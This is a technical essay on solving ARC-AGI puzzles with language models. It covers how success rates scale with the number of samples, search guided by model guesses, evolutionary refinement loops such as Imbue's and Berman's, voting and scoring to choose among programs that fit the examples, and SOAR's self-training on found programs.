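If each independent sample solves a task with probability p = 1/1,000, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds is 1% for k = 10, 63% for k = 1,000 and over 99% for k = 5,000. Success goes from very unlikely to nearly certain as k passes 1/p. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested a family of small language models on 128 competition mathematics problems and found that, on each problem, the probability of every attempt failing shrank exponentially with the number of attempts.

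A benchmark score is an average over tasks with very different values of p. Here are five imaginary tasks, each ten times as hard as the one above it:

| Chance per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
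| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Average** | **15%** | **35%** | **55%** | **75%** |

Every tenfold increase in samples makes one more task likely to be solved and raises the average by 20 points. The rise ends when no harder tasks remain, and at a million samples all five are practically certain to be solved.

The general case works the same way. Suppose that a share c of the tasks has p between 1/2 and 1, another share c has p between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down. The density of tasks at p is then c / (p ln 2), and the average success rate after k samples is the integral of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] · c / (p ln 2) over p from 0 to 1. Since [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / p equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, the integral comes out as

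(c / ln 2) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of k, so each doubling of k adds about c. A gain of three points per doubling therefore means that about 3% of the tasks fall in each factor-of-two range of p, or 10% in each factor-of-ten range. With c = 3%, the formula gives 32.5% at 1,024 samples and 35.5% at 2,048. Greenblatt measured 30% and 34% with the best prompt, which is close for such a crude assumption.

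Problems in real benchmarks may not be so evenly spread. Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the shape of the average curve for large k depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. If the density of problems there behaves like p^(b − 1), the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as k^(−b). For b near 0, the density is close to 1/p, which is the even spread assumed above. Greenblatt's straight line is then an approximation over a limited range. It has to fail before it passes 100%, and Greenblatt expected it to fail within ten more doublings.

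### Checking the curve, and what it costs

Greenblatt estimated that the best prompt would need 100,000 samples per task to reach 50% without revision. The reported slope gives nearly the same answer. Going from 30% at 1,024 samples to 50% takes 6.7 doublings, or about 104,000 samples. Starting from 34% at 2,048 samples gives about 83,000. By this estimate, the roughly 3,000 revisions improved accuracy as much as more than 80,000 fresh samples would have.

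For the plainest prompt, the estimate was 1.5 million samples. That is 10.5 doublings from 25%, at about 2.4 points each, so this prompt started lower and also improved more slowly with each doubling. In AlphaCode, the larger model likewise gained more from extra samples. Between a thousand and a million samples per problem, the solve rate rose by 13.2 points for a model with 9 billion parameters and by 14.9 for one with 41 billion. A better sampler can therefore need far fewer samples.

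ARC Prize's run offers another check. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the run used 2,048 programs per task, a quarter of Greenblatt's number. Two fewer doublings should lower the score by six points, and Greenblatt had found that allowing two guesses instead of three lowered it by another two. The predicted score is therefore 42%, and the measured scores were 42% and 43%. With standard errors of about five points, a match this close is partly luck.

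Other kinds of problem show similar curves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled repeatedly from language models on several kinds of task. The share of problems solved often rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, in some cases over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, one model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling.

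In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any sample is correct, which assumes a perfect way to identify the correct sample. AlphaCode's curve bent downwards at high sample counts when the system was limited to ten submissions. On ARC, selection relies mostly on checking programs against the example pairs, and some wrong programs pass that check.

ARC Prize saw the logarithmic curve as an argument against the whole approach. The organisers wrote that any brute-force search produces such a curve, and that beating ARC-AGI this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, whereas people consider only a handful of possible rules. Their estimate is reasonable if the sampler stays the same, since extending Greenblatt's line to 85% without revision gives roughly 270 million programs.

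Greenblatt soon reported, in replies to readers on Redwood Research's blog, that an updated version reached 36% with about 256 samples per task and only two guesses. The original system had needed thousands of first drafts to reach that score. Greenblatt also objected to the comparison with brute force, because randomly sampling from all possible Python programs would never have worked at this scale.

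### What limited the sampler in 2024

Many of the failures came from misreading the grids rather than from failing to find the rule. GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells, and it was already quite bad at 8 by 8. It often described shapes that were not there. Greenblatt tried several image sizes without much effect, and so put much of the work into text descriptions of the grids.

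GPT-4o also made simple coding mistakes. Off-by-one errors, such as moving a shape one cell too far, were very common, and a single one makes a program fail the verifier. Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 give an idea of how much coding mattered. GPT-4 stated a correct rule in English for 49 of the 100 tasks, but it turned only 33 of those rules into correct programs, even though a person had picked out the correct ones. Given rules written by people, it solved only 45 tasks, although some of those rules may have been unclear to a model.

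The prompt had no room for more worked examples, because Greenblatt judged that GPT-4o got worse beyond about 32,000 to 40,000 tokens. GPT-4o also wrote much shorter reasoning than the examples showed, whatever the instructions. OpenAI's interface made it cheap to draw many answers to one prompt, but charged again for the long prompt whenever GPT-4o had to continue from a program's output. This pricing favoured thousands of independent attempts over long chains of repairs.

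Greenblatt blamed GPT-4o's failures only partly on vision and coding, and thought that a smart person with only the text descriptions could do much better. Better models soon had much of the missing ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 a version of the reasoning model o3, trained on the public training tasks, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

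### Searching near the model's guesses

A program with one wrong detail fails the verifier, but it is still useful because it usually contains the right operations. *HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) counts which operations GPT-4o tends to use on a task, then runs an enumerative search that tries programs made of those operations first. GPT-4o therefore never needs to write a correct program itself.

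Suppose the correct program is `transpose`, `blanks_first`, `transpose`, written in the last section's DSL of 100 operations. GPT-4o writes 100 three-step guesses, all wrong, in which `transpose` occurs 120 times and `blanks_first` 60 times among the 300 steps. Barke and colleagues add one to every count so that no operation has probability zero. The estimated probabilities are then 121/400 for `transpose`, 61/400 for `blanks_first` and 1/400 for any operation missing from the guesses.

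Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives the correct program a probability of about 1.4%. At most 71 three-step programs can be that probable, so the search finds the correct one almost immediately, whereas an unguided search might try a million.

Barke and colleagues' real grammar is more complicated, since operations take arguments, but the principle is the same. Each rule of the grammar gets a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, and the search builds programs in order of total weight, lowest first. It works bottom-up, building small expressions first and reusing them inside larger ones. A language model cannot guide this search directly because it predicts text from left to right, while the search builds the inner parts of a program before the parts that surround them. The search can use a table of frequencies instead, because the frequencies don't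 depend on the order in which a program is built.

In one ARC task, each grey object had to take the colour of its single-cell neighbour. None of ten samples from GPT-4o was correct, and the most common one left out the condition that the neighbour must be a single cell. But nearly all used the right operations, and none used irrelevant ones such as moving or rotating. Guided by how often each operation appeared in the samples, the search found a correct program after about 220,000 candidates instead of 450,000, and in one minute instead of four and a half.

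The test set had 299 tasks, 160 from ARC and the rest involving text strings and numerical arrays. Search guided by the model's samples solved 58% of them. The same search without guidance solved 40%, and the 100 samples per task solved 2% on their own. GPT-4o solved none of the string tasks by itself, but its guesses helped the search solve five times as many of them. Ten samples per task worked nearly as well as 100, with a difference of at most two tasks on ARC.

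The 2% is not comparable with Greenblatt's results because GPT-4o had to write in an unfamiliar DSL instead of Python. The tasks were also a subset of ARC, chosen to involve distinct objects, which suited a DSL with 20 operations.

Frequencies don't show where in a program an operation belongs. In the falling-cells task, `transpose` is right for the first and last steps and wrong in the middle. Frequencies also give a very low probability to any operation missing from the guesses, which hurts the search most when the guesses are wrong. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) tries to fix both problems. It keeps each guess as a tree of operations, replaces the parts that break the grammar with blanks, and adds any fragment that occurs at least twice to the language as a new operation. This resembles DreamCoder's abstraction phase, except that the fragments come from guesses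 at a single task.

During the search, Narcissus scores each possible next operation by how often the guesses use it in the same context, how often they contain the fragment at all, and whether the program is about as long as the guesses. It adds a constant to every score so that the search can still reach every operation. Looking up these scores takes little compute, and the search never calls the language model again.

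Hinnerichs and colleagues tested this on 100 ARC tasks with Hodel's DSL, whose grammar has 320 rules. Each method could try a million programs or run for five minutes.

| Method | ARC tasks solved (of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Enumeration without guidance | 4 |
| Guidance by frequencies, two kinds of search | 10 and 12 |
| The language model's own guesses, if valid in the DSL | 13 |
| Narcissus | 40 |

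Most of the solved tasks therefore had no correct guess to start from. Hinnerichs and colleagues count any program that reproduces the given examples as a solution, so some of the 40 could, like the deleting function, fit the examples but fail on a new input.

The constant in the score mattered a great deal. On 587 puzzles about manipulating binary numbers, where the language model's guesses were nearly useless, enumeration without guidance solved about 300. Guiding the search by frequencies cut that to 102 with one kind of search and 57 with the other, while Narcissus solved 350. The other part of the score that helped most depended on the model. On 100 string tasks with short guesses from DeepSeek, ignoring the surroundings cut the number solved from about 46 to 24. GPT-4o's longer guesses rarely shared the same surroundings, and for those the count of repeated fragments mattered more.

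Hinnerichs and colleagues also tried sending failed guesses back to the language model with a description of the error. On the 160 object-based ARC tasks, three rounds of this raised the number solved from seven to eight, while Greenblatt's single round had added 13 points. Greenblatt drew about 3,000 revisions per task, compared with at most 15 from Hinnerichs and colleagues' five guesses and three rounds. GPT-4o was also revising Python, which is common in its training text, whereas a model may repeat its mistakes in a DSL that is rare there.

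## Revising programs and choosing among those that fit

Greenblatt's system repaired its failed programs once, while later systems repair them repeatedly, starting from each improved version. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly uses a feedback signal to make a program slightly better. ARC Prize (2025) named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" because the organisers saw such loops as the main driver of that year's progress.

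Several programs can reproduce every example but give different outputs for the test input, as the stacking and deleting functions do on the falling-cells task, so a solver must still choose among them.

### Evolving a population of programs

The AI company Imbue published a loop of this kind in 2026, along with its code. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* explains that for each task the system keeps a population of Python programs. At first the population contains a single program, which returns its input unchanged. The system then repeats these steps:

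1. Pick a parent program from the population at random, giving better programs a higher chance.
2. Ask a language model for a changed version of the parent, called a mutation. The prompt contains the example pairs, the test inputs, the parent's code, its accuracy on each example, and its output grids with the wrong cells highlighted. The model describes the rule in English before it writes the code.
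3. Run the new program on the example and test inputs, and discard it if none of its outputs has changed.
4. Score the new program and add it to the population.

The loop stops when two programs have passed a target score, or after 16 rounds. Most tasks finish well before the 16th round. The system then submits the two best-scoring distinct test outputs.

On the falling-cells task, a first mutation might move everything down two rows, and the next might add a floor.

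Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* explains how the system picks parents. Each program's chance is proportional to a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of its score, multiplied by a novelty bonus that shrinks as the program has more children. The sigmoid is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(f − m)))

where f is the program's score, s sets how sharply the system favours good programs, and m is a chosen percentile of the scores now in the population. Suppose that s = 10 and m = 0.75. A program that scores 0.9 then gets 0.82, and one that scores 0.6 gets 0.18, so the better program is 4.5 times as likely to become a parent. If the bonus is 1 divided by one plus the number of children, four children bring the better program down to 0.16, just below a weaker program that has none. No program's chance ever reaches zero.

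The best-scoring programs can all share one mistake. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, describes a task where 30 programs solve the first two examples and only one solves the third. If the system revises only the top ten, it discards the one program that contains the missing idea. Berman's system therefore also sends the language model a pool of parent programs, chosen so that every example has at least one program that does well on it. Imbue's version, called crossover, takes three parents a quarter of the time and asks the model for a program that combines their rules. Imbue also varies the instructions at random, sometimes asking for a small correction and sometimes for a completely new interpretation of the puzzle.

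### What the loop added

Imbue ran the same loop with the same prompts on three language models, using the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

| Language model | Score alone | Score with the loop | Cost per task with the loop | Share of failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
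| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

The last column is the gain divided by the model's failure rate without the loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 11.9% of the benchmark and the loop recovered 7.0 points, which is 59% of the failures. Imbue reports the gains as ratios, 2.8 times for Kimi and 1.8 times for Flash, and explains the small gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro as saturation. But a model that starts at 88.1% can't improve by more than a factor of 1.14, so a ratio is a poor measure when the starting score is high. The loop repaired a larger share of failures with stronger models, perhaps because models that write better first drafts also make better repairs.

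The 59% comes from about eight tasks solved out of 14, so its standard error is roughly 13 points. The rise from 25% to 42% is too large to be noise, but the rise from 42% to 59% might be. Both rises are also net, since the loop may have failed a few tasks that the model solved alone.

A more serious problem is that the loop gave each model many more attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have solved some of its 14 failed tasks on a second or third independent attempt. Imbue did not compare the loop with spending the same amount on independent attempts, so the table shows the combined effect of revision and repetition.

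The scores also come from public tasks. Imbue submitted its system for a semi-private test, but ARC Prize had put new community entries on hold. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems tested on both public and semi-private tasks scored lower on the semi-private ones, by an average of 2.0 points on version 2 and 10.8 on version 1, though only a few systems have both scores on version 2. A 2-point drop would still leave Imbue's score above 90%.

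### Repairing a program or starting again

Berman compared revision with fresh sampling at equal effort. On 60 training tasks, the system made 200 calls per task to Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model. It used them to write either 200 fresh programs or four generations of 50, with each generation after the first revising the best programs so far. The fresh programs solved 42 tasks and the four generations solved 45. Nineteen of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, often by fixing programs that were one or two cells away from correct. The experiment suggests that revision is at least as good as fresh sampling and perhaps slightly better, though a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

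A larger test found that the gain depends on what the system does after a failure. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used an open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its long reasoning mode turned off. With one call per task, the model solved 15.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Moghe and Chin then split the work between five "explorers", which studied the examples and wrote down patterns, and a "definer", which read all five reports, wrote a program, ran it on the examples and repaired it. This raised the score to 57.5%.

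When they removed the definer's feedback from the examples, the score fell by only 0.75 points. They then let the definer send out two new explorers when its program failed badly, giving them a summary of the failure and beginning again from their reports. This added 9.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 13.25, and raised the cost from $0.25 to $0.62 per task.

Moghe and Chin's explanation is that the definer cannot correct a wrong idea by making repairs. If it assumes that cells move by a fixed distance, highlighted errors will lead it to adjust the distance rather than drop the assumption. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the same difficulty. A wrong output grid shows that the rule is wrong somewhere, but gives little indication of which part to change.

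Some of the 9.75 points may come from the extra spending. However, drawing more definer programs from the same reports soon stopped helping, which suggests that the new reports mattered. The result needn't contradict the 13 points that Greenblatt gained from one round of revision. Greenblatt selected 12 different near misses from thousands of programs, so at least one was likely to contain the right idea, whereas Moghe and Chin's definer had only its own program to repair. Imbue asks for completely new readings and keeps weak programs in the population, which serves the same purpose as the new explorers.

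### Evolving rules in English

Berman's 2024 system wrote its rules in Python. It drew 250 programs from Sonnet 3.5, ranked them by the number of examples they reproduced and then by the number of correct cells, and revised the best over three more generations, for up to 500 programs per task. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 53.6% on the semi-private set of version 1, against 14% for Sonnet 3.5 alone. By the measure used above, the system repaired 46% of Sonnet 3.5's failures. Moghe and Chin put its cost at about $29 per task.

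For version 2, Berman replaced Python with plain English. Berman argues in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025) that version 2's rules are often too complex to express neatly in code, and that trying produces long programs that break easily. The new system used xAI's Grok-4 to write 30 sets of instructions per task. If none worked on every example, it revised the best five one at a time. If that failed too, it put the five best into one prompt and asked for five new ones. With at most 40 candidates instead of 500, it scored 79.6% on version 1 at $8.42 per task and 29.4% on version 2, both records at the time.

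An interpreter can't run English, so the system checks a rule by asking Grok-4 to apply it to each example input and comparing the resulting grids with the known outputs. Unlike running a program, this check can reject a correct rule. If Grok-4 applies a correct rule to each grid correctly 90% of the time, the rule passes all three examples only 73% of the time. The advantage of English is that the person or model applying the rule can use judgement. "Mirror the pattern across the line" covers a line of any colour, while a Python function handles only the cases its author thought to include.

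Berman's two scores can't show which language is better, because the underlying model changed as well. Other results suggest that the choice of language makes little difference. Eric Pang's 2025 system, a Python loop that also reuses programs from earlier tasks, scored 77.1% and 26.0% on the two versions, only a few points behind Berman's. Imbue tried evolving rules in English alone and found no significant gain, at much higher cost. Imbue's score of 95.1% with Python programs, though on public tasks, also counts against the idea that the rules of version 2 are too complex for code. Imbue kept a combination of an English description followed by code, in which the interpreter does the checking.

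### Letting several solvers vote

The company Poetiq runs several solvers side by side and submits the answers on which most of them agree. In the code that Hale (2025) published for Poetiq, each solver writes and revises its own programs, and the system groups the solvers by the test output they produced. It ranks groups whose programs reproduce every example first, from largest to smallest, and takes one answer from each group so that the two submissions differ. Two optional settings refine the vote. One also counts a solver whose program failed on an example, provided its test output matches that of a successful group. The other breaks ties in favour of the group that needed fewer rounds of revision, which roughly favours rules that are easier to find.

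Chollet and colleagues verified that Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task. It repaired a third of the failures, at about $130 for each additional task solved. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* compares it with Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own high-effort version of the model, which scored lower and cost more, at 45% and $77.16 per task. The same article reports that Poetiq made fewer than two requests per problem on average, but that is hard to reconcile with a 38-fold rise in cost.

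Poetiq repaired a smaller share of failures than Imbue did with Gemini 3 Flash, and it cost more than ten times as much per task. The systems used different models and evaluation sets, so this doesn't settle whether evolution is better than consensus. Imbue, which started from Poetiq's prompts, describes the difference as divergence versus convergence. Its loop is designed to keep the programs in a population different from one another, while Poetiq's relies on independent solvers reaching the same answer.

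### The same loop on mathematical problems

Google DeepMind had already used evolutionary loops of this kind for mathematics. In 2023, its FunSearch evolved programs that build cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line, in a space where each coordinate has three possible values. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. In 2025, its successor AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for that case, which dated from 1969. The verifier could check both results in full. It can go through all 130,816 pairs among the 512 points and confirm that the third point on each line is missing from the set. It can also expand the 48 products algebraically and confirm that they give the right answer for every pair of matrices. On an ARC task, the verifier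 checks a program on only about three inputs, while the score depends on its output for another one, so a perfect result on the examples is evidence that the program is right but not proof.

### How often a program that fits is wrong

Fitting the examples is stronger evidence that a program is correct for some programs and tasks than for others. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs for ARC and sampled up to 2,048 programs for each public evaluation task in version 1 of ARC. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all the examples gave the wrong test output.

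Rates for hand-built languages are in a similar range. The solver in *F3-AGI v4.0* (2026), which combines operations from a library, fitted the examples exactly on 61 version 1 evaluation tasks and got the test right on 53 of them, so 13% of its fits were wrong. This is a share of tasks, while Li and colleagues' rate is a share of programs, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also designed some of the operations after looking at examples from the first 50 tasks. *MADIL* (2025) lists 21 training tasks where its solver, which prefers short descriptions, fitted the examples but failed a test. The risk of this rose when a task had fewer examples and when the researchers allowed longer expressions.

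ARC-AGI-2 requires longer rules, and Favole and colleagues' evolutionary solver found programs that fit the examples for ten of its tasks, but only three were right. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and a language model's Python programs may be more sensible than randomly altered ones. Still, the 9% from version 1 may not carry over.

The chance of solving a task is the chance of finding a program that fits, multiplied by the chance that the chosen program is right. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) therefore treats precision on the test as equal in importance to the rate of programs that fit. The limiting factor varies by system. Moghe and Chin's two-stage system drew five programs per task, and choosing among them by fit alone achieved about 95% of what a perfect chooser could have. Better selection could hardly have helped, because most failed tasks had no correct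 candidate. Selection matters more when a system finds many programs that fit, as AlphaCode did.

### Weighing programs and counting votes

Bayes' rule is a standard way to choose among programs. It weights each program by its prior probability times the probability of the examples if that program were the true rule, the same product that guides DreamCoder's search. If the prior depends only on simplicity, a program that reproduces every example has a weight of 2^(−length in bits), and any other program has a weight of 0. Graded scores for programs that nearly fit help find promising ones to revise, but under this rule those programs have no effect on the final answer.

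A competition entry submits a grid, so what matters is the weight of each possible answer. An answer's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it, and the heaviest answer may not come from the shortest program. In a language of 100 operations, for example, a three-step program has a weight of one in a million and a four-step program one in 100 million. Suppose that, on the falling-cells task, one three-step program and 20 four-step programs stack the cells, while 150 four-step programs delete the 5. In units of one in 100 million, stacking has a weight of 100 + 20 = 120 and deleting has 150, so deleting gets 56% of the total even though the shortest program stacks the cells.

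Nobody can list all the Python programs that fit the examples, but a language model can sample programs. A system can draw many, discard those that don't fit, and count how often the rest produce each test output. These counts estimate the weight of each answer, with the model's probabilities in place of the simplicity prior. Majority voting then picks the answer with the largest estimated weight. Greenblatt's system chose its final answers in nearly this way.

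Li and colleagues instead drew one of the fitting programs at random. If a share q of these programs gives the right output, a random draw succeeds with probability q, while a majority vote on a large sample is almost certain to succeed once q is above one half. About half of the 9% of their programs that were wrong came from tasks where most of the fitting programs were right, so a vote would have eliminated those errors. Voting works even better when two guesses are allowed. The right answer is then sure to be one of the two most common whenever more than a third of the programs produce it, because three different answers can't each come from more than a third of the programs.

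Voting gets harder when good programs disagree on rare cases. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) addresses this for ordinary programming problems. Like AlphaCode, it runs the candidates on inputs whose correct outputs are unknown. It gives two programs partial credit for agreeing on some of the inputs and selects the program that disagrees least with all the others. An ARC task has only one or two test inputs, but a system could ask a language model to make up more grids of the same kind.

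If a model tends to misread a puzzle in one particular way, that misreading wins the vote among its programs, however many are sampled. Preferring simpler programs can also fail however many examples there are. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021) considers two programs that agree on every input except one. If the examples never include that input, any algorithm's best policy is always to choose the simpler program, so it will keep making the wrong choice if the other program is the true one.

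### When the test inputs break the pattern

Imbue uses task 1ae2feb7, from the public evaluation set of version 2, to show how this happens. In all three examples, a red vertical line divides the grid, with a small starting pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that doesn't run the full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. People quickly see that the line's colour and height and the pattern's side don't matter, though every example suggests that they do.

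An invented task with a simpler rule, mirroring a pattern across a line, has the same difficulty. Red is 2, yellow is 4 and green is 3. Suppose all the other examples also have a full-height red line with the pattern on its left.

```
             input          output

example    6 0 2 0 0      6 0 2 0 6
           0 8 2 0 0      0 8 2 8 0
           0 0 2 0 0      0 0 2 0 0

test A     6 0 4 0 0          ?
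           0 8 4 0 0
           0 0 0 0 0

test B     0 0 3 0 6          ?
           0 0 3 8 0
           0 0 3 0 0
```

The obvious program looks for a column of 2s and copies the cells on its left, reversed, to its right. It reproduces the output of every example. On both test inputs it finds no column of 2s, so it crashes or returns the grid unchanged. A system that ran the program on the test inputs could detect this without knowing the answers.

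A slightly more general program looks for a full column of any single colour. It still fails on test A, where the line is too short. On test B it finds the green line but copies the empty left side over the right, erasing the pattern without raising an error. A correct program has to find a line of any colour and height, then work out which side holds the pattern.

The example pairs can't separate these programs, because all of them score perfectly. A vote helps only if enough of the sampled programs are general, and a model given three examples with red lines will often hard-code the colour. Preferring simpler programs solves only part of the problem, because favouring fewer fixed colours selects for programs that accept a line of any colour, but favouring shorter code penalises the extra code that finds the right side.

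The solver does have one more piece of information, since it can see the test inputs even though their outputs are hidden. Imbue's score makes use of this. It is a weighted average of three parts:

- Fit to the examples counts for 90%. The score for each example depends on the number of correct cells, on a scale where copying the input unchanged gets 0.2 and a completely correct grid gets 0.9, plus a bonus of 0.1 for being completely correct.
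- A transfer score counts for 7%. A reasoning model reads the program and the test inputs and judges how well the program would apply to them. It can flag a fixed colour or direction, and also mistakes that appear only when the program runs on the test inputs.
- Simplicity counts for 3%. It depends on the length of the code and on how many fixed numbers, and fixed colours in particular, the code contains. Imbue found that among programs that fit the examples, simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right.

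The fit scale keeps programs that do nothing from scoring well. On the falling-cells task, returning the input unchanged gets 19 of the 27 output cells right but scores only 0.2. The program that moves everything down two rows gets the first example completely right and scores 1. On each of the other two examples, it fixes half of the wrong cells and scores 0.55, halfway between 0.2 and 0.9. Its average fit is 0.70.

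For the mirror task, suppose that the transfer judge gives the column-of-2s program 0.2 and the fully general program 0.9, and that their simplicity scores are 0.7 and 0.5, because the general one needs more code. Both fit the examples perfectly. The totals are then

column of 2s: 0.9 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.935

fully general: 0.9 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.978

The general program scores slightly higher, although simplicity alone would have favored the other. The difference is small, but when several programs fit perfectly, the last two parts of the score determine which one is chosen. They also affect the search, because a higher score makes a general program more likely to become a parent.

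The transfer score's 7% weight is sometimes enough to rank a program with an error above one that fits every example. A program that reproduces two of three examples and misses one cell of a large third grid has an average fit of about 0.97, which lowers its total by about 0.03. If its transfer score is 0.5 higher than that of a program with a perfect fit, it gains 0.035 and ranks above it. Under the Bayesian rule, one wrong cell eliminates a program. Tolerating small errors is reasonable during the search, since a program with the right general idea and one small bug may be a better parent than a perfect fit that will fail on the test, but it is riskier when choosing the final answer.

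The transfer score also makes checking depend on a language model again. If the judge shares the assumptions of the model that wrote the program, it can approve a program based on the same misreading. Imbue reports no run without the transfer score, so it is unknown how many of its solved tasks depended on that score.

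## Training the model on its own search and reusing found programs

Greenblatt's system wrote about 8,000 programs for each task and then discarded them, so it began the next task with the same model and the same prompts. A system can instead use its programs to help with later tasks, either by fine-tuning the model on them or by storing them in a library and putting some of them into later prompts.

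SOAR, the system in Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer's *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), alternates between searching for programs and fine-tuning the model on what the search produced.

### One round of SOAR

SOAR learns from the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, for which the test answers are available. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes 3,000 Python programs for each task.
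2. The model makes 3,000 repairs, with the wrong outputs shown in the prompt. A random draw picks the program to repair, favouring programs that reproduce more of the examples. The system can pick a repaired program again.
3. The system relabels the programs. It runs each one on the task's inputs and treats the results as the outputs of a new puzzle, which the program solves by construction.
4. The system selects up to 50 relabelled programs per task, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate. It also selects up to 50 repairs that turned a wrong program into a right one.
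5. Pourcel and colleagues fine-tune the original model on both sets and start the next round with the result.

The relabelling step, also called hindsight relabelling, is easiest to follow on the falling-cells task. Suppose the model writes this program, which moves every row down by two:

```python
def solve(grid):
    blank = [0] * len(grid[0])
    return [blank, blank] + grid[:-2]
```

It gets the first example right and fails the other two (dots stand for the empty cells, which the program reads as 0):

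```
             input      wanted     program's output

example 1    4 . .      . . .      . . .
             . . .      . . .      . . .
             . . .      4 . .      4 . .

example 2    . 2 .      . . .      . . .
             . . .      . . .      . . .
             . . 6      . 2 6      . 2 .

example 3    . . .      . . .      . . .
             7 . 3      . . .      . . .
             . . .      7 . 3      . . .
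```

SOAR drops the middle column. The inputs and the program's outputs now form a new puzzle, whose rule is "move everything down two rows", and the code above solves it correctly. Fine-tuning lowers −log P(f | x, f(x), t), where f is the program, x the example inputs and t the test input, so the model becomes more likely to write f when it sees that puzzle. The new puzzle and its program contain no information about falling cells, but they give the model practice in writing code to reproduce a change it sees between grids.

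The technique comes from reinforcement learning. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) gives the example of someone who sets out from A for B but ends up in C, and so has still found a way from A to C. DreamCoder invents tasks in a similar way, but it draws the programs for them at random from its library.

Relabelling can't correct a program that fits the examples but implements the wrong rule. The deleting function reproduces all three example outputs, so its relabelled puzzle has the same prompt as the original task, with the wrong program as the answer. On the training tasks, Pourcel and colleagues could use the test outputs to rank correct programs above such ones. When SOAR later trains on evaluation tasks, it has to rely on a vote among the programs, so a common misreading of a task can become training data.

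### What the training added

Pourcel and colleagues tested five open-weight models on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last three columns show results for trained models.

| Model | One program | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples and 3,000 repairs | Trained on its own programs | Trained on all five models' programs | After two more rounds on the evaluation tasks |
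| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 1.0 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.8 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

A single program from any of the three Qwen-2.5-Coder models almost never worked. The paper's text gives scores of 1.00% to 2.25%, a slightly wider range than in its tables. Search raised the scores a great deal, and for every model, repairing programs helped more than sampling extra ones.

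Over four rounds of training, the models gained 19 to 27 points on the 400 training tasks, with smaller gains in later rounds. But the programs they trained on came from those same tasks, so some of the gain could be due to remembering solutions. On the evaluation tasks, training a model on its own programs added only 2 to 9 points.

Training on programs from all five models helped much more, adding 14 to 19 points to the untrained scores. For the 7B model, this pool included programs by a model 17 times its size, so its gain wasn't strictly self-improvement. But learning from larger models can't fully explain the gains, because Mistral Large 2, the largest of the five, also improved far more with the pool than with its own programs. The pool was more varied, and its selection favoured shorter programs.

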